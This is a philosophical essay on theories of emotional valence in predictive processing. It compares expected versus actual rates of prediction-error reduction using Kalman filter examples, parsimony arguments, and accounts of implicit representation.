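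If the error stays at 2, precision drops until it reaches 0.25 and then stops changing. On this account, steady hunger should stop feeling bad once the system has learned how large its error is. Solms and Friston also say that affect registers a continuing need, which fits hunger better, but a change in precision alone can't explain that.

Solms writes that what we feel is the residual prediction error and its associated uncertainty. Taken literally, this contradicts the claim that only predictions are conscious. But Solms and Friston also say that the system infers the changes in uncertainty that it feels, and a precision estimate is a kind of prediction about how reliable a signal will be. If precision estimates count as predictions here, much of the disagreement disappears. Solms and Friston even hold that an expected rise in free energy is bad from the system's own perspective and an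 expected fall is good, which is close to affective inference theory.

Their evidence is mainly anatomical. Small injuries to the core of the brainstem can cause a coma, while large injuries to the cortex remove only some aspects of consciousness. Solms also cites the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who spent a week with five families whose children had hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cortex is missing. The children smiled, laughed and cried in ways that suited what was happening around them. Solms concludes that they had feelings, and that feelings arise in the brainstem.

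Even if he is right about where feelings arise, this doesn't settle whether people feel predictions or errors. On Solms and Friston's own account, the circuits that regulate temperature and hunger use both, so removing the cortex removes only some of the predictions and some of the errors.

Solms and Friston concede that an unconscious mechanism could conceivably register the same changes in uncertainty. They reply that evolution happened to use feeling, just as it happened to use legs for walking. That would explain why animals kept feelings once they had them, but not why a fall in precision feels like anything. Defenders of the expected rate have the same problem, because a forecast of rising error could also be bad for an animal without feeling bad to it.

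### Feelings as predictions about the body

Interoceptive inference theories already treat feelings as predictions, so the argument against the actual rate doesn't affect them. Interoception is the sense of the body's internal condition, including heartbeat, hunger and temperature. William James proposed in 1884 that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes. Anil Seth and others add that the brain predicts these changes and infers their causes, and that an emotion consists in such predictions. When the hiker meets the bear, her brain predicts a faster heartbeat, and the prediction helps speed up her heart. Her brain then infers that the bear caused the changes in her body, which makes the bear the object of her fear.

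Fernández Velasco and Loev object that these theories don't say what makes a feeling good or bad. People can notice their heartbeat without liking or disliking it, and patients with pain asymbolia recognise their pain but are indifferent to it. In 2018, Seth and Manos Tsakiris emphasised the predictions that control the body rather than those that only track it. But the brain may predict a racing heart whether someone meets a bear or a lover.

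Fernández Velasco and Loev think it would be self-defeating for bad feelings to depend on the brain predicting that the body will leave its safe range. In predictive processing, the body acts to fulfil the predictions that control it, so a brain that predicted a dangerous temperature would help to produce one.

The best reply distinguishes the prediction that controls the body from a forecast of what will happen to it. Suppose the hiker is stuck in the sun. Her brain keeps its controlling prediction at 37°C, so she sweats, but it also forecasts that her temperature will reach 39°C within an hour. No process in her body regulates her temperature toward 39°C. She feels bad because the forecast is above the 37°C target, and she looks for shade. The distance between forecast and target could also determine how bad she feels.

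This reply gives interoceptive theories an account of valence, but it does so by adding a forecast of how well the body will do, which is close to an expected rate. Fernández Velasco and Loev accept that an interoceptive theory that treats valence as expected free energy would agree with their own view. In their later article, they describe the two kinds of theory as complementary, with interoceptive theories supplying the bodily mechanism and theories of error dynamics supplying the valence.

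The theories still differ over pleasures that meet no obvious bodily need. The philosopher Jennifer Corns doubts that people have a mechanism for keeping the amount of Chopin they hear within a healthy range. An interoceptive theorist could say that music changes a listener's arousal, which her brain regulates. This might explain her goosebumps, but it doesn't explain why she loves one sonata and is bored by another that changes her arousal just as much. Affective inference theory is less restricted here, because it allows errors in predicting melodies to affect valence directly.

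### The actual rate as unconscious valence

Fernández Velasco and Loev suggest that the actual rate may still play a role as unconscious valence, steering behaviour without being felt. Joffily and Coricelli's simulated gambler used such a rate to adjust its learning, and did not need to feel anything to do so.

If this is right, the expected and actual rates could affect a person differently at the same time. If the pianist's errors are rising while she feels encouraged, the actual rate would make her brain give more weight to recent mistakes. She would then revise her technique as if things were going badly, even while feeling as if they were going well.

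But if the actual rate can steer her behaviour without being felt, the expected rate might too. So even if we knew that the forecast made her try the bar again, we couldn't infer that she feels the forecast.

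## Does estimating precision already amount to estimating the expected rate?

If feelings follow a forecast of prediction error, the brain needs a way to make that forecast. Fernández Velasco and Loev think estimates of precision already imply such a forecast, an idea that comes from Perrykkad and Hohwy's (2020) paper on fidgeting.

### A claim from a paper on fidgeting

Fidgeting is hard to explain in terms of predictive processing, because someone who taps her foot through a long meeting doesn't seem to be bringing about any state she expects. Perrykkad and Hohwy argue that such repetitive movements reduce the brain's uncertainty about the person's own states, which helps it keep reducing prediction error at the rate it expects. They explain self-stimulation in autism the same way, though the movements that work best for autistic people may differ from other people's.

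Perrykkad and Hohwy argue that the rate at which a system minimises an error depends partly on precision. People revise their beliefs faster when they think their data are reliable, and when they suspect the world often changes. They infer that creatures able to predict precision "implicitly hold (sub-personal) beliefs about the expected rate of error-minimisation", conditional on the data the creatures choose to sample. Since these beliefs are sub-personal, the creatures themselves need not believe anything about rates.

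In the fidgeting paper, expectations about the rate also influence which policy a person selects. A policy here is a set of actions that she has grouped together because they reduced error in similar situations before.

Fernández Velasco and Loev applied the claim to feelings. They had just replaced the actual rate with a prediction of it, which seemed to add a layer of computation. If estimating precision already provides that prediction, no extra computation is needed. But their claim that an organism implicitly estimates the expected rate as long as it calculates expected precision is stronger than the original paper's. In the original paper, precision only partly determines the rate, and the rate depends on what the organism samples.

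### A filter that tracks one quantity

We can test the claim on a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy readings. The example is only an illustration, and its numbers come from none of these papers. Suppose the filter tracks the temperature in a greenhouse. Besides its current estimate of the temperature, it has three variances:

- P is its uncertainty about the current estimate.
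- Q is the drift, or how much the temperature is likely to wander before the next reading.
- R is the noise in the thermometer.

A reading can differ from the prediction because the estimate was off, because the temperature has moved or because the thermometer is noisy. The filter's expected squared error is therefore P + Q + R. When the reading arrives, the filter revises its estimate by a share K of the error, and then updates its uncertainty:

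K = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)

P′ = (1 − K)(P + Q)

K is the learning rate, and P′ is the new value of P. The expected squared error for the following reading is P′ + Q + R. If drift and noise stay the same, they cancel when we subtract, so the expected fall in squared error is P − P′.

Suppose the filter starts with high uncertainty, with P = 4, Q = 1 and R = 2. Its learning rate is 5/7, or about 0.71, and its uncertainty drops to 1.43. Its expected squared error is 7 on this reading and 4.43 on the next, a fall of 2.57. Now suppose it starts with less uncertainty but more expected drift, with P = 1, Q = 3 and R = 2. Its learning rate is about 0.67, almost the same as before. But its uncertainty grows to 1.33, because one noisy reading can't offset all the uncertainty that drift adds, and its expected squared error rises by 0.33.

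| State of the filter | P | Q | R | K | P′ | Expected fall (P − P′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, little drift | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.43 | +2.57 |
| Confident, much drift | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Confident, even more drift | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.43 | −0.43 |
| Settled | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Confident, no drift | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | +0.33 |

If a feeling's valence matched the last column, the first state would be pleasant and the second slightly unpleasant, though the filter learns at nearly the same rate in both.

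The last column compares two expected errors. This suits affective inference theory better than measuring the fall from the error that actually occurs, which would make an unusually accurate prediction feel bad. If the filter in the first row made a prediction with a squared error of only 1, for example, its expected squared error next time would still be 4.43, a rise of 3.43. An unusually poor prediction would feel good, because the next error is likely to be smaller.

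### Why the learning rate leaves the sign open

The first and third rows differ only in that P and Q are swapped. Both have a learning rate of 0.71, the same new uncertainty, and an expected squared error of 7 on the coming reading, which makes its precision 1/7. Yet the expected error of the filter's estimate falls in one row and rises in the other. To tell which, we need to know how much of the uncertainty was already there and how much comes from drift.

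In the rows with P = 1, as the drift Q rises from 0 to 4, the learning rate climbs from 0.33 to 0.71 and the expected rate falls from +0.33 to −0.43. More reliable data raise both rates. If the noise in the settled filter fell from 2 to 1 and stayed there, its learning rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 and its expected rate from 0 to +0.33. So Perrykkad and Hohwy's two reasons for revising beliefs quickly have opposite effects on the expected rate. Someone who trusts her data should expect her errors to shrink faster, while someone who suspects that the world keeps changing should expect them to shrink more slowly, or to grow.

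The brain may register precision through gain, which is how strongly neurons respond. Solms writes that every neuron or group of neurons that signals prediction errors has its own changeable gain, and with it an implicit representation of precision. If the gain reflects only the learning rate, or only the precision of the coming error, it would be the same in the first and third rows, so the expected rate could not be inferred from it.

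Estimating precision gives the expected rate if the system also predicts how precision will change. Suppose it predicts that the precision of its errors will rise from 1/7 to 1/4.43. Precision is the inverse of variance, so this is the same as predicting that the squared error will fall from 7 to 4.43. On a charitable reading, Perrykkad and Hohwy mean this kind of prediction when they refer to creatures that can predict precision. Their claim is then correct for a system that forecasts precision from one moment to the next, but not for one that only estimates how precise its signals are now.

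A learner with a fixed learning rate and no estimate of variance implies even less. The device that always revises by three quarters of the error is consistent with P = 5, Q = 1 and R = 2, where the expected error falls by 3.5, and also with P = 1, Q = 5 and R = 2, where it rises by 0.5. Its constant rate doesn't show that it implicitly expects no change. A filter keeps the same learning rate forever only if its uncertainty has settled, but this device has no estimate of uncertainty to settle, and it would revise by three quarters whether its errors were shrinking or growing.

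### A value that no step uses

The filter adds the drift to its uncertainty, calculates K, revises its estimate and replaces P with P′. It never subtracts P′ from P. Anyone who knows P, Q and R can work out the expected fall before the reading comes in, just as anyone can work out the shop's profit from its ledger. But if an engineer added a line of code that calculated the fall and connected it to nothing else, every temperature estimate would stay the same. This leaves open whether a value that can be derived but isn't used counts as represented at all.

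A defender could point out that the expected rate is useful when a system acts, because it influences which policy the system selects. Suppose the filter with P = 4 and Q = 1 can read either a good thermometer with a noise variance of 2 or a bad one with a noise variance of 10, and will stay with its choice. The good thermometer would reduce its uncertainty to 1.43 and the bad one to 3.33, so the expected falls are 2.57 and 0.67. A filter that picks the larger fall will choose the good thermometer, but a filter that just picks the lower uncertainty will make the same choice without calculating any rates, because both options start from P = 4.

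These choices show which option has the higher expected rate, but not whether either rate is positive. With P = 1 and Q = 4, the same two thermometers would leave the filter with the same uncertainties, so it would make the same choice, but both expected rates would now be negative, at −0.43 and −2.33. A theory of valence needs the zero point as well as the order, because it has to distinguish feeling good from feeling only less bad.

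*Losing Ourselves*, an article on depersonalisation and meditation, gives the expected rate more to do. On its account, a system that selects a policy has prior expectations about how fast error will fall. It then evaluates whether it is doing better or worse than that, and the result helps to tune its precision estimates. A system that literally made this comparison would need the expected rate in a form that its other processes could read, so the rate would be explicit. (Some active-inference models do calculate a value of this sort.)

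But a system could detect poor progress without such a variable. For the filter in the first row, the expected squared errors are 7 and then 4.43. If the actual squared errors are 7 and 12, the second is larger than expected, and the system can respond by giving its model less weight. This requires comparing only one error with one variance. A single bad reading would be weak evidence, though, and the filter would need several to distinguish slow progress from chance.

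### When would a system expect things to get worse?

If there is no drift, the expected fall is P² / (P + R), which can't be negative. A filter that models the world as constant therefore never predicts that it will get worse. If valence followed this filter's expected rate, no feeling would be unpleasant.

A poor model isn't enough by itself to make the filter's expected rate negative. Suppose the greenhouse is cooling steadily, but the filter treats the temperature as constant. As the filter becomes more confident, it gives new readings less and less weight, and its errors grow. It still expects them to shrink, so according to affective inference theory it would feel good while it failed. Its expected rate can become negative only if it comes to expect change, rightly or wrongly. A filter that overestimates the drift may expect a rise in error that never comes, which is one way a poor model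 could produce unwarranted bad feelings.

Even with drift, the expected changes soon fade. From the first row, the successive expected falls are 2.57, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02. From the second row, uncertainty grows from 1 to 1.33 and levels off at about 1.37. Once the filter has settled, its expected change is zero, however large its errors are, so a filter like this can't produce months of dread or lasting hope.

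A further limitation is that none of these numbers depends on the readings. P, K and P′ follow from the starting uncertainty, the drift and the noise, so the filter produces the same series of expected rates whether its predictions turn out well or badly. If the pianist's brain worked this way, the rate it expected at bar 12 would depend only on how often she had tried the bar. After a week that rate would be close to zero, and she would have no reason to feel encouraged.

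Her encouragement makes sense if her brain also forecasts that the drift or the noise will change. A settled filter with P = 1, Q = 1 and R = 2 has an expected squared error of 4. If her brain forecasts that her playing will become steadier, so that the noise drops to 1 by the next attempt, the expected squared error is 3. The expected fall of 1 comes entirely from the forecast of lower noise, and it could occur on a day when she plays no better than before.

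### What a brain would need in addition

To make such forecasts, a brain has to learn from its errors how noisy its input is and how changeable, or volatile, it is. The more elaborate of Joffily and Coricelli's two simulated gamblers estimated volatility explicitly. The expected fall in error is then the total present expected error minus the total next one, and P − P′ is only part of that difference.

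In *The effect of uncertainty on prediction error in the action perception loop*, participants could control their prediction error by how they moved a mouse. The researchers used eye position to measure this error as the divergence between the path of the hand and the path of the stimulus. They predicted that variability and volatility would independently affect how participants moved, which policies they selected and how well they minimised error. Separating the two seems important because noise lowers the filter's learning rate and drift raises it. However, these eye movements measure the error people are making, not the rate at which they expect it to fall.

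Precision also changes with the setting. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* gives the example of trusting our eyes in daylight and relying more on hearing or touch in the dark. It concludes that the brain needs to be able to estimate expected uncertainty, and takes up a suggestion from Solms that bodily arousal could do this. Arousal would respond to changes in expected uncertainty, and the brain could follow those changes by sensing, for instance, a faster heartbeat. This would make expected uncertainty easier for the brain to estimate, but at least part of the estimate would be explicit, because a faster heartbeat is a distinct state that other processes can use.

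When a creature can choose how to act, the expected rate depends on what it chooses to sample. Suppose the settled filter tracks the position of the foot-tapper's foot, and she gets a useful signal only when the foot moves. If she taps, the expected squared error stays at 4, but if she keeps still, her brain misses a reading, the drift adds up, and the expected squared error for the next reading is 5. This fits the idea that fidgeting maintains a rate, since tapping prevents a decline without improving anything. But the same variances then imply an expected rate of 0 if she taps and −1 if she doesn't, so while she is undecided, there is no single rate for her feeling to correspond to. Her brain could average the two, which at even odds gives −0.5, but it would then need the probability of each action as well as the precisions.

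A brain also has many such estimates at once. Solms stresses that every sensation, action and level of the hierarchy must have its own precision. Suppose one level is in the state shown in the first row and another is in the state shown in the second. Their expected rates add up to +2.24, or to −0.76 if errors at the second level count ten times as much. Neither filter determines these weights, and the errors may not be in the same units, since one level might predict finger positions and another harmonies.

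Free energy offers a principled way to add them up. For a single error e with precision ω, Solms gives the formula

F = ½ × (e²ω − log ω)

The first term is the precision-weighted error. Its expected value under the filter is always 1, because ω is the inverse of the expected squared error. A theory that tied valence to the expected change in precision-weighted error alone would therefore predict that a well-calibrated system never feels anything. The second term does change, so free energy is expected to fall by ½ × log(7/4.43), or about 0.23, in the first row of the table and to rise by about 0.03 in the second. The signs agree with the table, the units cancel, and the total is an expected fall of about 0.20.

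But a single total can't explain all of Fernández Velasco and Loev's cases. Their music listener is unhappy about the next few notes and happy about the piece as a whole, because her expected rates differ on the two timescales. One filter with constant drift and noise can't produce this combination, because its expected error moves in a single direction until it settles. She would need separate estimates for the notes and the piece, and a rule for which rates combine and which remain separate feelings.

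The brain may not hold these estimates in one place. According to *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, the brain's hierarchy and distributed circuits make it hard to say where affect could update precision. The article proposes two parallel hierarchies, one for affect and one for self-efficacy, a person's sense of what she is able to do. There is a similar difficulty with the implicit rate. If one circuit registers the noise in a signal and another registers how changeable its source is, someone who could inspect both might calculate an expected rate, even though no part of the brain has all the numbers to do so.

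## Is the implicit estimate the simplest explanation of valence?

Fernández Velasco and Loev think a theory of valence should try simple quantities before complicated ones, and they claim that the expected rate is simpler than the actual one. Their argument has five steps, of which they leave the fourth unstated:

1. The brain estimates precision anyway.
2. A system that estimates precision thereby has an implicit estimate of the expected rate.
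3. So the expected rate requires no further computation.
4. The actual rate does require further computation.
5. So the expected rate is a more parsimonious candidate for valence than the actual rate.

The second step holds only for a system that forecasts how precision will change. Even if brains do this, the fourth step is doubtful. When an error falls from 10 to 8, the actual rate is 2 whether or not the brain computes it. That rate follows from the two errors, just as the expected rate follows from the forecasts of precision. So if the expected rate needs no extra computation because it follows from something the brain already has, neither does the actual rate.

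### What to count

Dubova (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "parsimony" in scientific modelling. One concerns how flexibly a model can fit data, which depends largely on its free parameters, the numbers researchers adjust to make it fit. The other concerns how many meaningful components the model has, such as causes, mechanisms or variables. In a theory of valence, these components include the kinds of quantity in the theory, the variables the brain is assumed to represent and the calculations it is assumed to perform.

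The table lists what each candidate for valence adds to a brain that already computes errors and forecasts precision. For the last column, suppose researchers can measure a person's errors and ask her to rate her feelings on a scale where zero is neutral. They need one parameter to convert errors or rates into ratings and another for the noise in the ratings. To calculate her expected rate, they also need her initial uncertainty and the drift she expects, both relative to the noise in her signals.

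| Candidate for valence | Kinds of quantity added | Variables added | Calculations added | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | None | None | None | 2, or 3 with a threshold for good feelings |
| Actual rate | The rate | None, or the previous error if the brain uses the rate | None, or one subtraction | 2 |
| Implicit expected rate | The rate and a forecast of it | None | None | At least 4 |
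| Explicit expected rate | The rate and a forecast of it | The forecast | One subtraction | At least 4 |

The expected rate adds fewer variables and calculations than the actual rate only if we assume that the brain calculates the actual rate but leaves the expected rate implicit. If both are implicit, neither adds any. If both are explicit, each needs a subtraction. The expected rate does worse in the other two columns.

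Fernández Velasco and Loev could defend the uneven comparison. They hold that only predictions can be conscious, so the brain would have to represent the actual rate before anyone could feel it, whereas the expected rate is already a prediction. But this defense relies on their earlier argument about conscious content, so parsimony gives someone who rejects that argument no separate reason to prefer the expected rate.

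### Two savings that do not add up

Fernández Velasco and Loev also cite the simulated gambler in *Emotional Valence and the Free Energy Principle* as central support for linking valence to changes in error. The gambler saved computation by using changes in free energy instead of an explicit estimate of volatility. But a brain needs that estimate to forecast precision in a changing world, so the gambler lacks the estimate that is supposed to provide the expected rate without extra computation.

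A brain can't both use valence in place of a volatility estimate and base unpleasant feelings on its model's forecasts of rising error. If it leaves volatility out, as the gambler did, its model never forecasts a rise in error, so feelings that followed those forecasts would never be unpleasant. If it estimates volatility, it doesn't need valence to replace that estimate, and the simulation no longer shows that valence saves anything.

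The best reply is that the two arguments have different purposes. The simulation shows that a system can use changes in error to adjust its learning, and this remains true even if brains also estimate volatility. Estimating precision then takes no extra resources, because the brain needs those estimates for perception and attention whichever theory of feeling is right.

This reply is reasonable, but it limits the argument to people who already accept that the brain forecasts precision. It also removes the function valence had in the simulation. A brain with a good estimate of volatility can set its learning rate from that estimate, so defenders of the expected rate need to propose another function for valence, such as helping to select policies.

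### Can a value that nothing computes explain anything?

The brain doesn't have to calculate the implicit expected rate, but for that reason the rate may have no effect of its own. If the precision estimates already account for what a person learns and does, adding the rate they imply doesn't improve the explanation.

A debate about chimpanzees raises a similar worry. When a subordinate chimpanzee avoids food that a dominant one has seen, one hypothesis is that it forms beliefs about the dominant's behaviour, then beliefs about the dominant's mind, and then acts. Another is that it acts directly on its beliefs about behaviour. According to *Snipping or Editing?*, the philosopher Elliott Sober suggests that the second hypothesis can leave out an intervening variable, the beliefs about the dominant's mind. It may be possible to leave out the expected rate too, if it is a step between precision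 and behaviour.

How much this would show depends on which form of Ockham's razor we use. In *Ockham's Razors*, Sober distinguishes a razor of silence, under which we stay agnostic about causes we don't need, from a razor of denial, under which we conclude that they don't exist. Denial makes little sense for the implicit rate, because the number follows from the precisions. Silence is more appropriate, so we shouldn't claim that the rate explains a feeling until we have found something it explains.

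A defender can answer that people often explain events by quantities nobody has calculated. A shop can close because it is making a loss, even if its ledger has no column for profit. Profit explains why many different combinations of takings and costs lead to the same result, even though it isn't a further cause alongside them.

The expected rate would explain feelings in this way if different combinations of variances with the same expected rate produced equally pleasant feelings. For example, if the filter that tracks a greenhouse temperature has an uncertainty of 2, a drift of 0 and a noise of 2, its learning rate is 0.50 and its expected squared error falls from 4 to 3. If all three variances are 3, its learning rate is 0.67 and its expected squared error falls from 9 to 8. The fall is 1 in both cases. If people in two such states felt equally good, and the same held for other combinations,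 the expected rate would explain a similarity in feeling that neither the learning rate nor the size of the error does.

Even so, the shop's loss has an effect only because takings and costs pass through the same account, whose balance combines them physically without anyone doing the sum. For feelings to depend on the expected rate, something in the brain must similarly combine the estimates that imply that rate. This process might not produce a separate variable for the rate, but it would still add some complexity.

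### Utility minus expected utility

Another theory can make the same claim to come free. Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, define valence as the utility of what an agent observes minus the utility it expected:

V = U − EU

Active inference represents an agent's preferences as probabilities, with higher probabilities for preferred outcomes. U is the logarithm of the observation's probability under those preferences. EU is the average of U over the observations the agent predicts, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

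Suppose a woman is looking for her wallet, and her preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to finding it in the next place she looks and 0.1 to not finding it. The utilities are about −0.11 and −2.30. If she thinks she has an even chance of finding it there, her expected utility is −1.20, so her valence is +1.10 if she finds it and −1.10 if she doesn't. If she is 95% sure, her valence is +0.11 if she finds it and −2.09 if she doesn't. Being more confident therefore makes success less pleasant and failure more unpleasant.

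Agents of this kind already calculate expected utility when they choose what to do, since it is one of the two terms in expected free energy (the other is information gain). So if using a quantity the brain already computes counts in favor of a theory of valence, it favors the utility theory at least as much as affective inference theory. The utility theory also doesn't require tracking how errors change over time, and Pattisapu and colleagues stress that their account of valence has no hierarchy.

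Pattisapu and colleagues add a measure of arousal, which is the agent's uncertainty about the state of the world after an observation. To test both measures, they simulated an agent searching a network of locations for an object, which it detected with a probability of 0.95 when it searched the right location. They varied whether the object was there and what the agent believed at the start, and they labelled the agent's emotions by its position on a standard chart of valence and arousal. An agent that was confidently wrong about the location went from calm to angry when it didn't find the object, then became relaxed when it found it elsewhere. If the object was missing and the agent's model didn't allow for that, the agent moved between anger and depression. The simulation shows that the formulas give sensible labels, but it doesn't test them on anyone's feelings.

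The utility theory doesn't explain anticipation well. By the agent's own estimates, the average of U − EU over the outcomes it predicts is always zero. An agent waiting for bad news would therefore feel neither good nor bad until it observed something better or worse than expected. A forecast of rising error, by contrast, could be unpleasant during the wait. The utility theory also doesn't explain the pianist's encouragement at bar 12. If she prefers a clean attempt, the breakdown should have negative valence, or neutral valence if she was certain it would happen.

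### Valence without a generative model

In October 2026, Balduzzi proposed a theory of valence that doesn't require the brain to predict anything. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* bases valence on how responsive a system is. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, and his shows how much each of a system's actions, including the firing of a neuron, would change in response to a slight change in each of its internal settings.

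The scale of a Jacobian is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which measures their overall size. If a system has one action and two settings, with sensitivities of 3 and 4, its scale is 5. If both sensitivities halve, the scale drops to 2.5. When the scale is zero, no change in the settings would affect anything the system does. Balduzzi calls the states with zero scale the terminal set, which roughly means death.

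Valence, on his definition, is the rate at which the logarithm of the scale changes because of the system's internal inputs:

v = Σ (∂λ/∂u) × (du/dt)

Here λ is the logarithm of the scale and u is an internal input, such as a pain receptor's activity, a hunger signal or a forecast of energy reserves. The formula multiplies each input's effect on λ by that input's rate of change, then adds up the results. Moving away from the terminal set feels good and moving towards it feels bad. An anaesthetic also reduces responsiveness, but not through an internal input, so the drop isn't felt.

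Balduzzi restricts valence to subjects of experience that run down unless they act to sustain themselves. A language model doesn't qualify, because nothing it does affects its power supply.

The logarithm explains why food is more pleasant to a hungry person. In Balduzzi's model of a body, an energy reserve E multiplies all activity by E/(E + E₀), where E₀ is a constant. With E₀ at 1, a meal that raises the reserve from 0.5 to 1.5 raises λ by 0.59. The same meal raises λ by only 0.01 if the reserve is already at 9. Balduzzi also divides valence among the system's actions. Hunger is diffuse because a hunger signal changes all of these actions in proportion. Pain has a location because an injury changes responses most where it occurs.

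His evidence comes from seven experiments on this simulated body, most of them run on ten randomly generated systems. When he blocked the signal of the energy reserve and stopped the body from feeding itself, the reserve ran down but valence stayed at zero. When he drove the signal down artificially, valence became negative even though the reserve was full enough. These results follow from his definitions, as he acknowledges, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it.

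In two later experiments, the systems learned more of their response to injury. When a body learned how strongly its pain receptors should reduce activity, it came to feel an injury more if it took more energy to repair. When hunger could also influence this response, all ten systems learned to rest less after an injury as they got hungrier. Balduzzi compares this with evidence that hunger suppresses inflammatory pain in mice. But he built the route from hunger to pain into the model, and learning determined only the direction and strength of its effect.

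Forecasts can still matter in this theory as one kind of internal input. In another simulation, a cue falsely signaled a coming loss of energy. Valence fell at the cue and became positive when the cue ended, though the reserve hardly changed. Balduzzi also predicts that an error of the same size in forecasting the reserve will feel worse when the reserve is low. This does not follow from affective inference theory unless low reserves change how fast the brain expects its errors to shrink.

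Balduzzi's theory appears simpler than every candidate in the table because it needs no generative model, and so no prediction errors or precisions. It does use a Jacobian, but a system with smooth responses has one without having to calculate it. The theory also has other components, including a terminal set, variables that the system has to maintain, and a boundary between internal and external inputs, and it relies on a separate hypothesis that Jacobians shape experience. How simple it is depends on whether we count these.

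It also fits some feelings better than others. Like error dynamics theory, it treats valence as a rate, so it has trouble explaining steady pain. Balduzzi replies that strong lasting pain tends to intensify, and concedes that pain which persists while its signals stay constant would count against his account. The pianist's encouragement is even harder to explain. Another failed attempt at bar 12 doesn't obviously change any signal about her energy or her tissues, and Balduzzi would need evidence that the attempt improves a forecast about them.

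### When is simplicity evidence?

Several quantities are already available, so we need a reason to think that simplicity is a guide to which one feelings follow. Sober says in *When is the simpler theory better?* that simpler theories are obviously easier to remember, manipulate and test. He thinks the hard problem is why simplicity should bear on what the world is like, and he offers two answers, one based on likelihoods and one on model selection.

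On the first answer, a simpler hypothesis can make the data more probable. If two things vary together, for example, a common cause may make this more likely than two separate causes would. On the second, simplicity helps to estimate how well a model will predict new data. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, explains this with a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which gives each model a score:

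score = log-likelihood − k

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data at its best-fitting parameter values, and k is the number of parameters. A more flexible model fits the existing data better partly by fitting noise, which won't recur in new data. Subtracting k corrects for this.

Sober's example is a made-up study of lung cancer in four groups of 1,000 people. There are 3 cases in the group with neither exposure, 30 in the group that smokes, 20 in the group exposed to asbestos and 50 in the group with both exposures. If the two risks add up, the last group should have 47 cases. A model with an extra parameter for the interaction can account for the three extra cases, but this raises the log-likelihood by only about 0.05, less than the penalty of 1 for the added parameter. The additive model therefore gets the better score, although both models have the same two causes.

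By this standard, neither the number of calculations a brain performs nor the kind of state a theory posits is evidence in itself. An argument that evolution favours mechanisms that use few resources would need its own evidence. Sober makes a similar criticism of Lloyd Morgan's canon, the rule that we shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Morgan tried to base this rule on Darwin's theory, but Sober thinks he failed.

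Adding another kind of state can even make a model simpler. Sober compares two models of four chimpanzee experiments. In one, the subordinate chimpanzee has separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present, and the model needs six parameters. In the other, it has one belief about what the dominant chimpanzee saw, and the model needs only two, because that belief explains what the subordinate does in every experiment.

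The expected rate could be justified in the same way. Researchers might estimate a person's uncertainty and expected drift from how she learns, then use the same values to predict her feelings. The theory of feeling would then need only two parameters of its own, the same number as a theory that uses the actual rate. If researchers instead had to fit new values of uncertainty and drift to her feelings, these two extra parameters would have to raise the log-likelihood by more than 2 to justify including them.

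A good score would be evidence that the expected rate predicts feelings, but not that valence consists in it. Akaike's method estimates predictive accuracy, and Sober points out that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one. The score would also be the same whether the expected rate is implicit or explicit, since both versions predict the same ratings from the same parameters. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look in the brain for a state that represents the rate.

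## Can something a system represents only implicitly be part of conscious experience?

Suppose neuroscientists look for the expected rate in the pianist's brain and find only the estimates it follows from. One state stands for how noisy her playing is now and another for how noisy it will be at the next attempt, but none stands for the resulting fall in error. Affective inference theory allows for this, but it then has to explain how she could feel a value that nothing in her brain stands for.

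According to Kirsh (2009), in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*, psychologists usually call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words, and implicit if people can neither articulate it nor make it directly conscious. An implicit estimate in that sense would be unconscious by definition. The sense used here leaves open whether an implicit estimate can be part of conscious experience.

### The chess program that wants its queen out

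Dennett gave the best-known example of implicit information. The designer of a chess program told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained no representation with that content, and the habit emerged from everything else the program did.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Dennett explains in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988) that Fodor wanted beliefs and desires to be real states with definite contents and causal effects. Fodor granted that a system can follow rules it doesn't represent, but he argued that the thoughts those rules operate on have to be explicit. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this view, the chess program can have its habit without representing it, but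 it has to represent the position on the board to respond to it.

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) agrees with Dennett that a system can have information it doesn't represent, but denies that such information amounts to belief. He describes several ways a system can have such information. A program that looks for faults in a circuit may check the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. While it checks the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even if it keeps no record of this. Information can also depend on the surroundings. Directions that count turns and end at a parked car will get a visitor to Cummins's house without stating where it is, but will fail if the car has moved. A program can also carry out a rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled.

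The expected rate doesn't fit any of these cases well. If the pianist's brain keeps her at bar 12 only while it forecasts improvement, her staying there carries the information that her errors should fall. But something in her brain must have checked the forecast, just as the program had to check the power supply. The parked car fits the actual rate better, because that rate depends on the world as well as on the learner.

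The rubber band is a good model for a lasting tendency, such as persistence at hard tasks. But encouragement comes and goes, and a value that can change from one attempt to the next is more like the position on the chess program's board than the program's habit with its queen. Cummins agrees with Fodor that the program represents the position.

### What makes information explicit?

In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) ties explicitness to how readily a system can use information. He counts information as explicit if the system can access it in constant time, meaning that the time doesn't grow with the amount stored. For example, a shopkeeper can read yesterday's takings at a glance from the last line of her ledger, but to find her best day of the year she has to go through every entry, which takes longer as the ledger fills up.

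The filter that tracks a greenhouse temperature never calculates the expected rate, so it can't use it, even though the rate may seem almost explicit by this standard. The filter stores its current uncertainty and calculates its next one, and subtracting one from the other would take the same time however long the filter had been running.

Defenders can reply that implicitness is a matter of degree. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) draws on Kirsh's distinction between structural views, which concern how a system stores information, and process views, which concern how the system uses that information. The article combines the two and treats explicitness as a continuous dimension. The expected rate might then be explicit enough for someone to feel it, even if no separate variable represents it.

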